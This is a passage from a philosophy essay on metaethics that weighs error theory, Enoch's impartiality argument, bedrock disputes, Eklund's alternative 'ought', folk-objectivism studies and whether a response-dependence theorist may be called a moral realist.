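Without the first premise, Leo could say, "I know this is wrong, but I have no reason to avoid doing wrong", and he might be right. Error theorists can support the fourth premise by arguing that all reasons for action ultimately depend on a person's ends. They can also say that a demand built into the universe would be unlike anything else we know. Joyce admits that error theorists have trouble saying exactly what would be strange about such a demand, and often resort to metaphors, such as the universe taking sides. But he suggests that the difficulty could arise because there is something mysterious about morality itself.

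Ben can reject the first premise if he thinks Leo has no reason to stop, but Ana has to reject the fourth. She can point out that Leo has a reason to believe the dog is in pain, because it is howling, even if he would rather not believe it. If reasons never held independently of what people want, someone who wanted to keep believing in objective values might have no reason to accept Mackie's argument. Mackie expected this kind of reply, and said objectivists should look for "companions in guilt", other things we accept that are just as strange.

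The comparison with reasons for belief shows that a reason need not be mysterious just because it doesn't depend on a desire, but it doesn't show that any reasons for action are like this. As Joyce notes, someone can hold that reasons for action depend on our ends without holding the same about reasons for belief. Ana can fairly ask why the two should differ, but she hasn't yet shown that they don't.

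### Vikings and samurai

Ben doesn't need demands built into the universe, but Joyce raises a different problem for theories like his. Suppose I am thinking of stealing a newspaper. Firth's ideal observer might disapprove of the theft, drunken Vikings might cheer it, medieval samurai might find it dishonourable, and Soviet revolutionaries might think it obligatory. All these could be facts about the same theft. Joyce asks why I should care very much about one of them and ignore the rest, since calling it "moral wrongness" does not make it matter.

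Ben can reply that few people choose among these judges from scratch. Most of us already recoil from cruelty and distrust our reactions when we are ignorant or have something to gain. Asking what informed and impartial people would feel improves on something we already rely on, while asking what drunken Vikings would feel does not. This is a good answer for most people, but not for Leo, who has no such reaction to improve. It also weakens the more Ben idealises the judges because, as Joyce observes, if they are too unlike us, it is no longer clear why their reactions should matter to us.

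Ben could instead appeal to the reactions that Leo would have if he were informed and had reflected fully. This would make it easier to explain why Leo should care. But Leo would still feel nothing, so tormenting the dog wouldn't be wrong for him. When Ben said "this is wrong" and Leo said "no, it isn't", each would be talking about his own idealised reactions, and they might not be contradicting each other. Ben wants to say that cruelty is wrong for everyone, so he can't accept this.

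Ana faces a version of the problem too. The philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith imagined someone learning about objective values and duties and asking, "what if I am not interested?" If Ana thinks that wrongness is just causing needless suffering, Leo can ask why he should care about that. If she thinks that wrongness is a further fact that includes his having a reason to stop, she has an answer, but it depends on the kind of reason that Mackie found so strange. Neither Ana nor Ben can make Leo care by giving him a theory. Ana can still say that his indifference doesn't affect whether he has a reason, but Ben can say this only if he explains why other people's reactions have authority over Leo.

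### Enoch on when to compromise

Enoch thinks objectivity also matters to how people should settle disagreements. He made this argument in *How Objectivity Matters* and developed it in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film. They should find an impartial solution, such as tossing a coin or taking turns, rather than simply insist on what they each want. Enoch calls this principle Impartiality.

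The requirement to settle disagreements impartially doesn't usually apply to disagreements about facts. Björnsson and Francén Olinder illustrate this in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism* with two people trying to defuse a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire, and the other thinks they should cut the blue one. The first person shouldn't agree to toss a coin.

Enoch thinks that moral disagreements are more like the one about the bomb. Suppose that two researchers can test a drug either by a method that causes animals serious pain or by a more expensive method that doesn't. One thinks that causing the pain would be wrong, and the other sees nothing wrong with it. The first researcher may stand her ground. Mancuso (2017), in *Enoch’s “Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought” Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality*, sets out the argument in steps, which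 come to this:

1. Suppose that moral judgements merely report preferences, like a preference for tennis.
2. Then moral conflicts are merely conflicts of preference.
3. In such conflicts people should seek an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground.
4. So it is wrong to stand one's ground in moral conflicts.
5. But in some moral conflicts it is permissible to do so.
6. So moral judgements do not merely report preferences.

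The third step is doubtful as a general rule, and Enoch accepts that it has many exceptions. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, point out that if you have two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one. They suspect the tennis example is persuasive because both friends want above all to spend the afternoon together. When people in a moral disagreement need just as much to cooperate, they should often compromise too. If a child will die unless two rescuers agree on a plan, and each thinks a different plan is slightly better morally, they should toss a coin.

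Manne and Sobel propose that people may stand their ground when it is particularly important that they get their way, whatever kind of disagreement it is. In one of their examples, Jack and Jill are a married couple who share their evening meals. Both think it is morally fine to eat shrimp, but Jack loves it and Jill finds it disgusting. This is only a clash of preferences, but Jill may still refuse to eat shrimp, because it is more important for people to be able to refuse a food than to get every food they like. By contrast, two friends who disagree mildly about which of two charities does more good should probably compromise, even though their disagreement is moral.

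Björnsson and Francén Olinder offer another explanation of Enoch's examples. They suggest that to think an act is right is to think it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. Someone who insists on tennis gives her own preference extra weight just because it is hers. But if we think the researcher is right about the animals, we already think her method gives everyone's interests their proper weight, so we have less reason to want her to compromise. Expressivists and some relativists could accept this explanation without accepting objective moral facts.

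Even if Enoch is right about mere preferences, his argument has less force against Ben. Leo might say, "You hate this and I like it, so let's toss a coin." Ben can answer that he is making a claim about how informed and impartial human beings would react, not setting his own taste against Leo's, and that Leo could be wrong about that claim. Suppose two caterers disagree about which dish most of their guests will enjoy. The one who knows the guests better doesn't have to toss a coin, even though the disagreement is about other people's tastes.

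Enoch means his argument to apply to many theories that base morality on people's responses, not only crude subjectivism. According to Mancuso, he makes an exception for theories that appeal to responses people *necessarily* share. Ben's theory doesn't fall under this exception, since the horror isn't shared by Leo or by people like Dora, who approve of cruelty because of the drug in the water supply. If Ben met Dora, they could agree about what humans would feel with and without the drug, and have no further fact about reactions to disagree over. They would still want different things, and if Impartiality applied, Ben should be willing to toss a coin to decide what happens to the dog.

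Ben can reply that a coin toss would be impartial between him and Dora but would ignore the dog, which also has something at stake. He can add, with Manne and Sobel, that the dog's pain is too important to leave to chance. But Dora may not think the pain is important at all. Manne and Sobel leave open whether theories like Ben's can explain importance that is more than importance *to* someone. So Enoch's argument works best against theories based on individual preference, and is a problem for Ben only when he deals with people outside the group whose reactions he relies on.

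### When the words run out

Ana and Ben have been using the word "reason" to say what they disagree about, but their friend may ask them to give up that word too. Suppose they return to Chalmers's method of elimination and ban "wrong", "reason", "ought", "should" and "merit". They can still say that the dog is in pain, that most people would recoil and that Leo wouldn't. They agree about all of that, so they seem to have nothing left to disagree about.

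Chalmers considers a similar case in which a Kantian, who thinks that right acts follow certain principles, argues with a consequentialist, who thinks that right acts are those with the best consequences. If they replace "right" with "right1" and "right2", they can agree about which acts are right1 and which are right2. They may still disagree about whether people ought to do what is right1. But "ought" means much the same here as "right", and replacing it in the same way raises the same difficulty. Once they have banned every moral word, they probably can't state any disagreement.

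The method would normally lead Chalmers to call such a dispute verbal. He thinks that would be a mistake here, because the two sides have run out of words for what they disagree about. He calls this a bedrock dispute, meaning a real disagreement that people cannot restate in more basic terms. Another of his examples is whether mice are conscious. Two people might agree about how mice behave and how their brains work but disagree about whether there is anything it is like to be a mouse. If they couldn't use the word "conscious" or any equivalent, they might be unable to say what they disagreed about, but they could still disagree.

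This defence is convenient for anyone losing an argument, and Chalmers says people can use it only rarely. If two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine and use but not about whether it is a "car", they are arguing about a word. He thinks "physicalism" is like "car" in this respect. "Ought" seems different, because someone could know everything about the dog, Leo and human psychology and still wonder whether Leo ought to stop.

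G. E. Moore made a similar argument, known as the open question argument, in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose someone defines "good" as "pleasant". Then asking whether pleasant things are good should be like asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. But it seems to be a real question, even to people who understand both words, so Moore concluded that the definition was wrong. The same argument applies to Ben's theory. Ana and Ben can both sensibly ask, "Humans would all abhor it, but ought we to follow that?" Nobody who understood the words could sensibly ask this if "people ought not to do this" just meant "informed and impartial humans would recoil from this".

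People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is, so Moore's argument is better evidence about meanings than about what things are. Ben can therefore say that an act's wrongness consists in how humans would react to it, even though "wrong" does not mean anything about human reactions. Chalmers allows for this reply by distinguishing bedrock concepts, which we can't explain in more basic terms, from fundamental properties. The concept of consciousness might be bedrock even if consciousness is entirely physical. Ben could likewise accept that "ought" expresses a bedrock concept and still defend his theory.

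Chalmers says that open-question arguments and repeated failures to define a concept can help show that it is bedrock. But he thinks such conclusions are nearly always tentative, since people may later find more basic terms. He also can't rule out a view on which no moral concept is more basic than the others. On that view, we might explain "ought" through words such as "murder" as readily as the reverse. But the whole family of moral words might still be bedrock if people needed at least one of them to state their moral disagreements.

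Philosophers' moral theories also affect what they count as bedrock. Chalmers notes that some subjectivists may hold that no moral concept is bedrock. On their view, if two people agree on all the non-moral facts, any remaining moral dispute is verbal and depends on whose preferences they are talking about. Expressivists are likely to disagree, and may use an open question argument to defend their position. So when Ana and Ben's friend says that people who agree about all the reactions can only be arguing about a word, he is taking a side in the dispute, because he assumes that nothing like Ana's "ought" is bedrock and Ana thinks it is.

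The word "makes" in Ana and Ben's disagreement about cruelty may also be hard to replace. They disagree about whether human horror is part of what *makes* cruelty wrong, meaning part of what explains its wrongness. Chalmers lists explanation among the concepts that might "just possibly" be bedrock, and observes that many philosophical disputes become disputes over what explains what. If Ana and Ben can't define "makes" in simpler terms, that alone doesn't show that they are misunderstanding each other.

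### People with a different "ought"

If "ought" is bedrock, a community with a different "ought" could present a harder problem than Leo does. Moral Twin Earth raised the question of whether two communities' moral words refer to the same thing. Eklund's *The Normative Pluriverse* (2020) asks what follows if they don't. He imagines a community that uses "ought" to decide what to do, just as we do, but applies it to different acts because the word has a different meaning there, not because anyone has a false belief. If Dora's people were like this, we could write their word as "ought\*". It might then be true that they ought to rescue the dog and also that they ought\* to let it howl.

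Some alternatives to "ought" give nobody reason to worry. Eklund, for example, defines "ought+" to apply to whatever people ought to do, except helping someone across the street on a Thursday. But Dora's people use "ought\*" to guide their lives as we use "ought" to guide ours, so it seems fair to ask which word anyone should follow.

"Should" belongs to our language. If we ask which word people *ought* to follow, the answer is probably ours, and if Dora's people ask which one they *ought\** to follow, the answer is probably theirs. Asking which word refers to what humans abhor has a clear answer, but it isn't the question we had in mind. In a chapter of Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, Eklund presents this as a dilemma. Either there is a further question that nobody can state, or there is only what people ought to do and what they ought\*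 to do. Many of us would find the second option hard to accept, especially if people ought\* to do things we think abhorrent.

Eklund was responding to Justin Clarke-Doane, who compared ethics with geometry. Different geometries give different answers about parallel lines, and we can accept that each is true of its own kind of line. Clarke-Doane argued that we can't settle ethics this way, because we still have to decide what to do. Someone standing near the dog must either help it or not. Eklund agrees that there is a problem but thinks Clarke-Doane has misidentified it. Someone who knows what she ought to do can decide on that basis, even if she also knows what she ought\* to do. But it is unclear whether anything favours deciding by what she ought to do rather than by what she ought\* to do.

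Objective facts don't solve this problem for Ana. What people ought to do and what they ought\* to do could both be independent of everyone's attitudes. Dora's people could then be following objective facts as faithfully as Ana does, without making any obvious mistake. Eklund uses "ardent realist" for someone who still thinks there is a correct answer about which word to follow. Ana seems to be one, since she thinks Dora has missed something, not merely chosen a different standard.

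Ana could answer that "ought\*" is impossible. Perhaps any word that people use to settle what to do, as we use "ought", must refer to the same thing as "ought". Dora's people would then be talking about what they ought to do, and would be mistaken about it. But Eklund points out that the problem could return if another community used its words slightly differently. If it does, Ana has to say that there is a right answer to a question she can't put into words, whereas the Kantian and the consequentialist could use "ought" to state their disagreement.

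## What ordinary moral talk commits speakers to, and who may use the word "realism"

Ana and Ben have found several disagreements they can state without the word "realism". Their friend may accept this and still ask which of them may use the word. One way to find out is to look at how philosophers use "realism" and how everyone uses "wrong". Ordinary use matters because, on Sayre-McCord's definition, Ben is a realist only if his theory captures what people ordinarily mean by "wrong". If people who call cruelty wrong are claiming that it is wrong whatever anyone feels, facts about people's horror at cruelty can't make their claim true.

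### Mackie on what moral judgements claim

Mackie thought that ordinary moral judgements include a claim to objectivity, and that this claim is part of what moral words mean. In *Ethics* he imagined someone wondering whether it would be wrong to take part in research on germ warfare. This person may already know how he and other people feel about such research, but he also wants to know whether it would be wrong in itself.

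Ben agrees with Mackie that there are no objective values, so he has to explain his use of the word "realism". He could deny that people claim objectivity when they make moral judgements, and say that the man considering germ warfare is really asking how informed and impartial people would react, even if the man wouldn't put it that way. Or he could accept Mackie's account of what people claim, but argue that human reactions come close enough to what they have in mind.

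Some everyday habits count against Mackie's account. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce notes that people happily take an expert's word about plate tectonics but are reluctant to adopt a moral view just because an expert holds it. This reluctance would be odd if they thought moral facts were like facts about the Earth's crust. But it doesn't clearly support Ben either. If wrongness depended on how idealised people would react, a good enough psychologist could be an expert on it, and people would probably be just as reluctant to take the psychologist's word.

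### Whether a close match may take the name

Scientists once thought that atoms were indivisible by definition. When physicists split them, people kept the word "atom" and dropped the requirement. Chemists once believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. When they found that no such substance existed, they concluded that there was no phlogiston, instead of giving the name to something else.

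Lewis's view of naming explains both cases. In *Richard Joyce, Essays in Moral Skepticism*, a review of Joyce's collected essays, Isserow (2020) compares what people believe about a thing to a job description. A word refers to whatever fits the description. If nothing fits perfectly, the word may still refer to something that comes close enough, as "atom" does. If nothing comes close enough, the word refers to nothing.

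A job description for wrongness might include the following requirements.

| What people may expect of wrongness | Does Ben's candidate meet it? |
|---|---|
| Cruelty and slavery are wrong | Yes, if he is right about how idealised people would react |
| Whole societies can be mistaken about what is wrong | Yes |
| An act that is wrong is wrong no matter who is judging it | Yes, by the standard of human reactions |
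| Even Leo, who feels nothing for the dog, has a reason not to do what is wrong | Only if other people's reactions can give him one |
| Wrongness does not depend on anyone's reactions to the act | No |

Mackie thought the last two requirements were essential and that nothing could meet them. Lewis's distinction between strict and loose speech allows a less demanding answer. Loosely speaking, the name can go to something that "deserves it imperfectly", and Lewis offered his own theory of value as an account of what that thing is.

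In an earlier essay, "Morality Schmorality", Joyce argued that philosophers who accept a near match have defended only a "schmorality", something that resembles morality without being it. But in *Metaethical Pluralism* he took Lewis's suggestion seriously. If our concept of wrongness doesn't settle how close a match must be, we can make it more precise in either direction. One person may require a perfect match and conclude that nothing is wrong, while another accepts a near match and concludes that cruelty is wrong. Joyce argued that neither has made a mistake, and that there may be no fact about which of them is correct.

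If Joyce is right, the verbal-dispute argument works much better for Ben and Mackie than for the pair the friend applied it to. Ben and Mackie could agree about how human beings react and that no values exist independently of those reactions. If they stopped using the word "wrong", they might have little left to disagree about except whether to keep using it. Ana would still disagree with them both, since she thinks something fits the whole job description.

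Isserow objects to leaving the choice to "temperament", as Lewis put it. She suspects that Lewis meant a philosopher's general method, not a mood or a taste. His own method was to assume that everyday beliefs are more or less correct, and never to put forward a theory he couldn't believe in his "least philosophical and most commonsensical moments". Someone who follows this method has a good reason to avoid concluding that nothing is morally wrong. So there may be a fact about which side a particular philosopher ought to take, given their other commitments. Isserow admits that this is close to Joyce's conclusion.

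A more basic difficulty is deciding which requirements are essential. Joyce concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that philosophers have no accepted method for this and no workable account of when two people have the same concept. Some philosophers also think that features of the world, rather than descriptions in people's heads, determine what a word refers to, so speakers may be badly mistaken about what they are talking about. On that view, even if everyone believed that wrongness was objective, the word "wrong" might refer to something that wasn't.

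### What people say when researchers ask them

Mackie's claim about ordinary moral judgements is partly a claim about ordinary people, and psychologists have tried to test it. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students marked each statement as true, false or an opinion. The researchers then chose five statements on which each student had a strong view, and told the student that someone else disagreed. They asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was.

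Students scored 3 if they had called a statement true or false and thought the other person was mistaken, 1 if they had called it an opinion and thought neither person need be mistaken, and 2 if their answers were mixed. In a second experiment, with 76 students, the researchers replaced the question about truth and opinion with one about whether there could be a correct answer. The average scores were as follows:

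| | Facts | Ethics | Conventions | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.91 | 2.56 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Second experiment | 2.70 | 2.60 | 1.97 | 1.43 |

On average, the students treated ethics much more like fact than like taste. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports a similar result from two later studies. But the students' answers varied widely between moral issues. In the first experiment, 61% called it true that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, while 92% said that the permissibility of abortion was a matter of opinion. Strength of feeling doesn't fully explain this variation. The students strongly agreed that it is good to give anonymously to charity, yet only 36% called this true. Only 13 of the 50 put all the ethical statements they rated in the same category.

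These experiments would not have distinguished Ben from Ana. Ben thinks it is true that cruelty is wrong and that anyone who denies it is mistaken, so he would have scored 3. Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, similarly criticizes the question about truth, which people can answer the same way whether or not they think moral truths depend on attitudes. Joyce cites Hopster to support his complaint that many such studies seem to measure absolutism instead of objectivism. Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, adds that students who chose "opinion" may have been denying that moral claims can be true or false at all. So the question separated people who think moral claims can be true or false from people who don't, and both Ana and Ben think they can.

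Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to improve on earlier studies. They first explained the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether participants understood it. They then asked participants to choose between several theories of morality, metaphors for moral facts, and comparisons with other subjects. For example, participants could say that moral facts are discovered, that cultures invent them, or that they are illusions. Participants also interpreted moral disagreements, both in general and about particular issues such as the death penalty.

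The researchers recruited 172 people online and at an American college, and kept 117 after removing those who seemed careless or confused. These participants chose an anti-realist option 77% of the time when asked about morality in general, and nearly 90% of the time when asked about particular issues. The most popular views were that moral truth depends on a person's culture and that it depends on the individual.

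The choice of options may have raised these figures. Four of the six options were anti-realist both on the question about theories and when participants compared morality with other subjects, such as science or personal taste. People answering at random would therefore have chosen an anti-realist option about 67% of the time. Participants did so 68% of the time on the question about theories, but 79% of the time when comparing morality with other subjects.

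None of the options described a theory like Ben's. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that they left out response-dependence, which they didn't expect to be popular. Ben would have had to reject the option that made wrongness depend on what most people in a culture believe. When asked about disagreements over cruelty, even between people from different cultures, he would have said that one side was right and the other wrong. The researchers would have scored those answers as realist.

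In *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022) asked participants whether people could make progress on a question, know its answer or be mistaken about it, and whether this would involve an objective truth or only the perspective of some culture or individual. They analysed answers from 409 people. About half considered whole subjects, such as morality and science, and the rest considered particular statements. For morality as a whole, 45–48% of answers were objectivist, compared with 78–84% for science. The answers about morality were close to those about social conventions and personal preferences.

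However, the answers about scientific statements suggest that many people were confused. Participants were asked about the claims that the Earth is flat, that Boston is further north than Miami, and that the chemical formula for water is H2O. They said in only 46% of answers that someone could be mistaken about these claims by failing to grasp an objective truth. It is hard to believe that most people think Boston's location is a matter of perspective. Bush and Moss (2020) conclude that existing methods do not reliably measure what people believe about the nature of morality. According to Pölzler and colleagues, almost half of the participants in Bush and Moss's study misunderstood the intended meaning of "objective".

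### If ordinary usage is mixed

The evidence is too weak to show whether most people agree with Ana. The most consistent finding is that people's answers vary with the issue and the situation. People are more likely to call a moral claim objective if they think most others accept it. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2011 that people were more willing to say that both sides of a moral disagreement could be right if the two sides came from very different cultures. Later research suggests that participants gave this answer because they assumed that people from distant cultures had misunderstood the act in question.

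Michael Gill and Don Loeb argue that philosophers were wrong to expect a single answer. Moral talk may carry a claim to objectivity in some contexts but not in others, or people may never have settled whether it does. Hopster points out that philosophers can miss this variation if they use uncontroversial examples, such as torturing innocent people, which tend to bring out objectivist intuitions. Tormenting a dog for fun is another such example, and if Ana and Ben had started with abortion instead, Ana's view might have seemed less like common sense.

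Objectivists can reply as David Brink did when he defended moral realism in 1989. He said he was interested in what people's moral thinking presupposes, whether or not they have noticed it, and was not predicting the results of an opinion poll. People can follow a rule of grammar without being able to state it, and they might similarly treat moral questions as having objective answers while telling a researcher that morality is a matter of opinion. Pölzler and colleagues tried to meet this reply by putting their questions to 99 philosophers and philosophy students, and again did not find that most answers were objectivist. But professional philosophers have theories to defend, so they are an imperfect guide to what other people would say after reflection.

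Mixed usage would make it harder for Mackie to claim that all moral judgements are untrue because they all claim objectivity. It would not automatically show that Ben is right, since many people who don't claim objectivity seem to have their own culture or personal opinion in mind, not the reactions of idealised human beings. It could even support error theory for a different reason. Joyce mentions the possibility that moral words made sense within a religious view of the world but have become too confused to express truths without it. "Cruelty is wrong" would then be untrue because it no longer makes a definite enough claim.

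### What philosophers call themselves

"Realism" is a philosophers' word, and philosophers are divided over moral realism. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while 26% accepted or leaned towards moral anti-realism. In the 2009 survey, the figures were 56% and 28%.

These figures don't show how many philosophers agree with Ana, because the question did not define either term. A philosopher with Ben's view might choose "realism" after reading Sayre-McCord, or "anti-realism" after reading Joyce. The figures could also change if philosophers began to use the word differently without changing their minds about morality. A separate question in the 2020 survey offered constructivism as an alternative to two kinds of realism, and about a fifth of respondents chose it. Constructivists typically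 hold that moral truths depend on the standpoint of those who make moral judgements, but the headline figures don't show which of them call themselves realists.

Crispin Wright, whom Joyce quotes, says that for most audiences a philosopher who claims to be a realist about ethics has "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". This slightly exaggerates, since a listener does learn that the speaker probably thinks some moral claims are true. But the listener still has to ask what she thinks makes them true.

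### Why people argue about a word

Ana and Ben may have reasons to care whether Ben is called a realist, even if they disagree only about the label. Chalmers accepts that a verbal dispute can matter if the choice of word affects people's lives. For example, two lawyers might agree about everything an interrogator did to a prisoner but disagree about whether it was "torture", and the answer could decide whether the interrogator goes to prison.

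David Plunkett and Tim Sundell developed this idea in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). One of their examples, from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, is about the racehorse Secretariat. Some people said that Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century, and others said that a horse couldn't be an athlete. Both sides knew how fast he was and how many races he had won. If one side used "athlete" for any animal that excels at a sport, and the other used it only for humans, both could have been speaking truly. Yet Plunkett and Sundell think the two sides really disagreed, because each was recommending its own way of using the word. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The word's meaning mattered to both sides because people honour athletes, and they were deciding whether a horse should share that honour.

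Ana and Ben may be doing something similar with "realist". Suppose Ben says "I am a moral realist" because he wants people to see that he takes cruelty seriously, and Ana says "No, you aren't" because she wants to keep the word for people who think wrongness is independent of human feelings. They would have to discuss what the word is useful for. A dictionary couldn't settle the matter, because neither would just be reporting how English speakers use the word.

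Labels of this kind also affect how people judge one another. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies of how people see relativists and objectivists. Participants thought relativists were more tolerant and empathic, and generally preferred them as companions, but thought objectivists were more serious about morality. When the researchers described particular moral issues, these impressions also depended on whether participants agreed with the person they were judging. Ben is not a relativist, but he might reasonably worry that people will treat him as one if he calls himself an anti-realist.

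The researchers suggest that people may choose how objective to sound partly to signal how much disagreement they will tolerate. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants gave different answers when asked how to make a good impression on someone who agreed or disagreed with them, but telling them that such a person would evaluate them did not change their answers.

### What to call Ben

The best reason to call Ben a realist is that he believes in moral facts. "Anti-realist" suggests to many people that he doesn't, and it hides what he and Ana agree on when they argue with Mackie.

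However, many listeners will take "realist" to mean that Ben agrees with Ana. *Debate*, the 2025 forum post discussed earlier, defines moral realism as the view that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. If Ben told its readers that he was a moral realist, they would expect him to say that human reactions have nothing to do with what makes cruelty wrong. They might also think he had to answer Street's evolutionary dilemma, even though she aimed it at the kind of independence he denies. Ana's narrower use of the word is more convenient for discussing arguments like Street's.

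This gives Ben a reason to consider his audience, though it doesn't make the narrow definition correct and the broad one incorrect. Among philosophers he can call himself a minimal realist and add that he rejects robust realism. With anyone else he would do better to avoid both labels and say that cruelty really is wrong, but wouldn't be if human beings, even at their most informed and impartial, had no tendency to recoil from it. If he adopts the repaired version of his theory, which ties "wrong" to the reactions people have now, he must instead say that cruelty really is wrong and that those reactions help to make it wrong.
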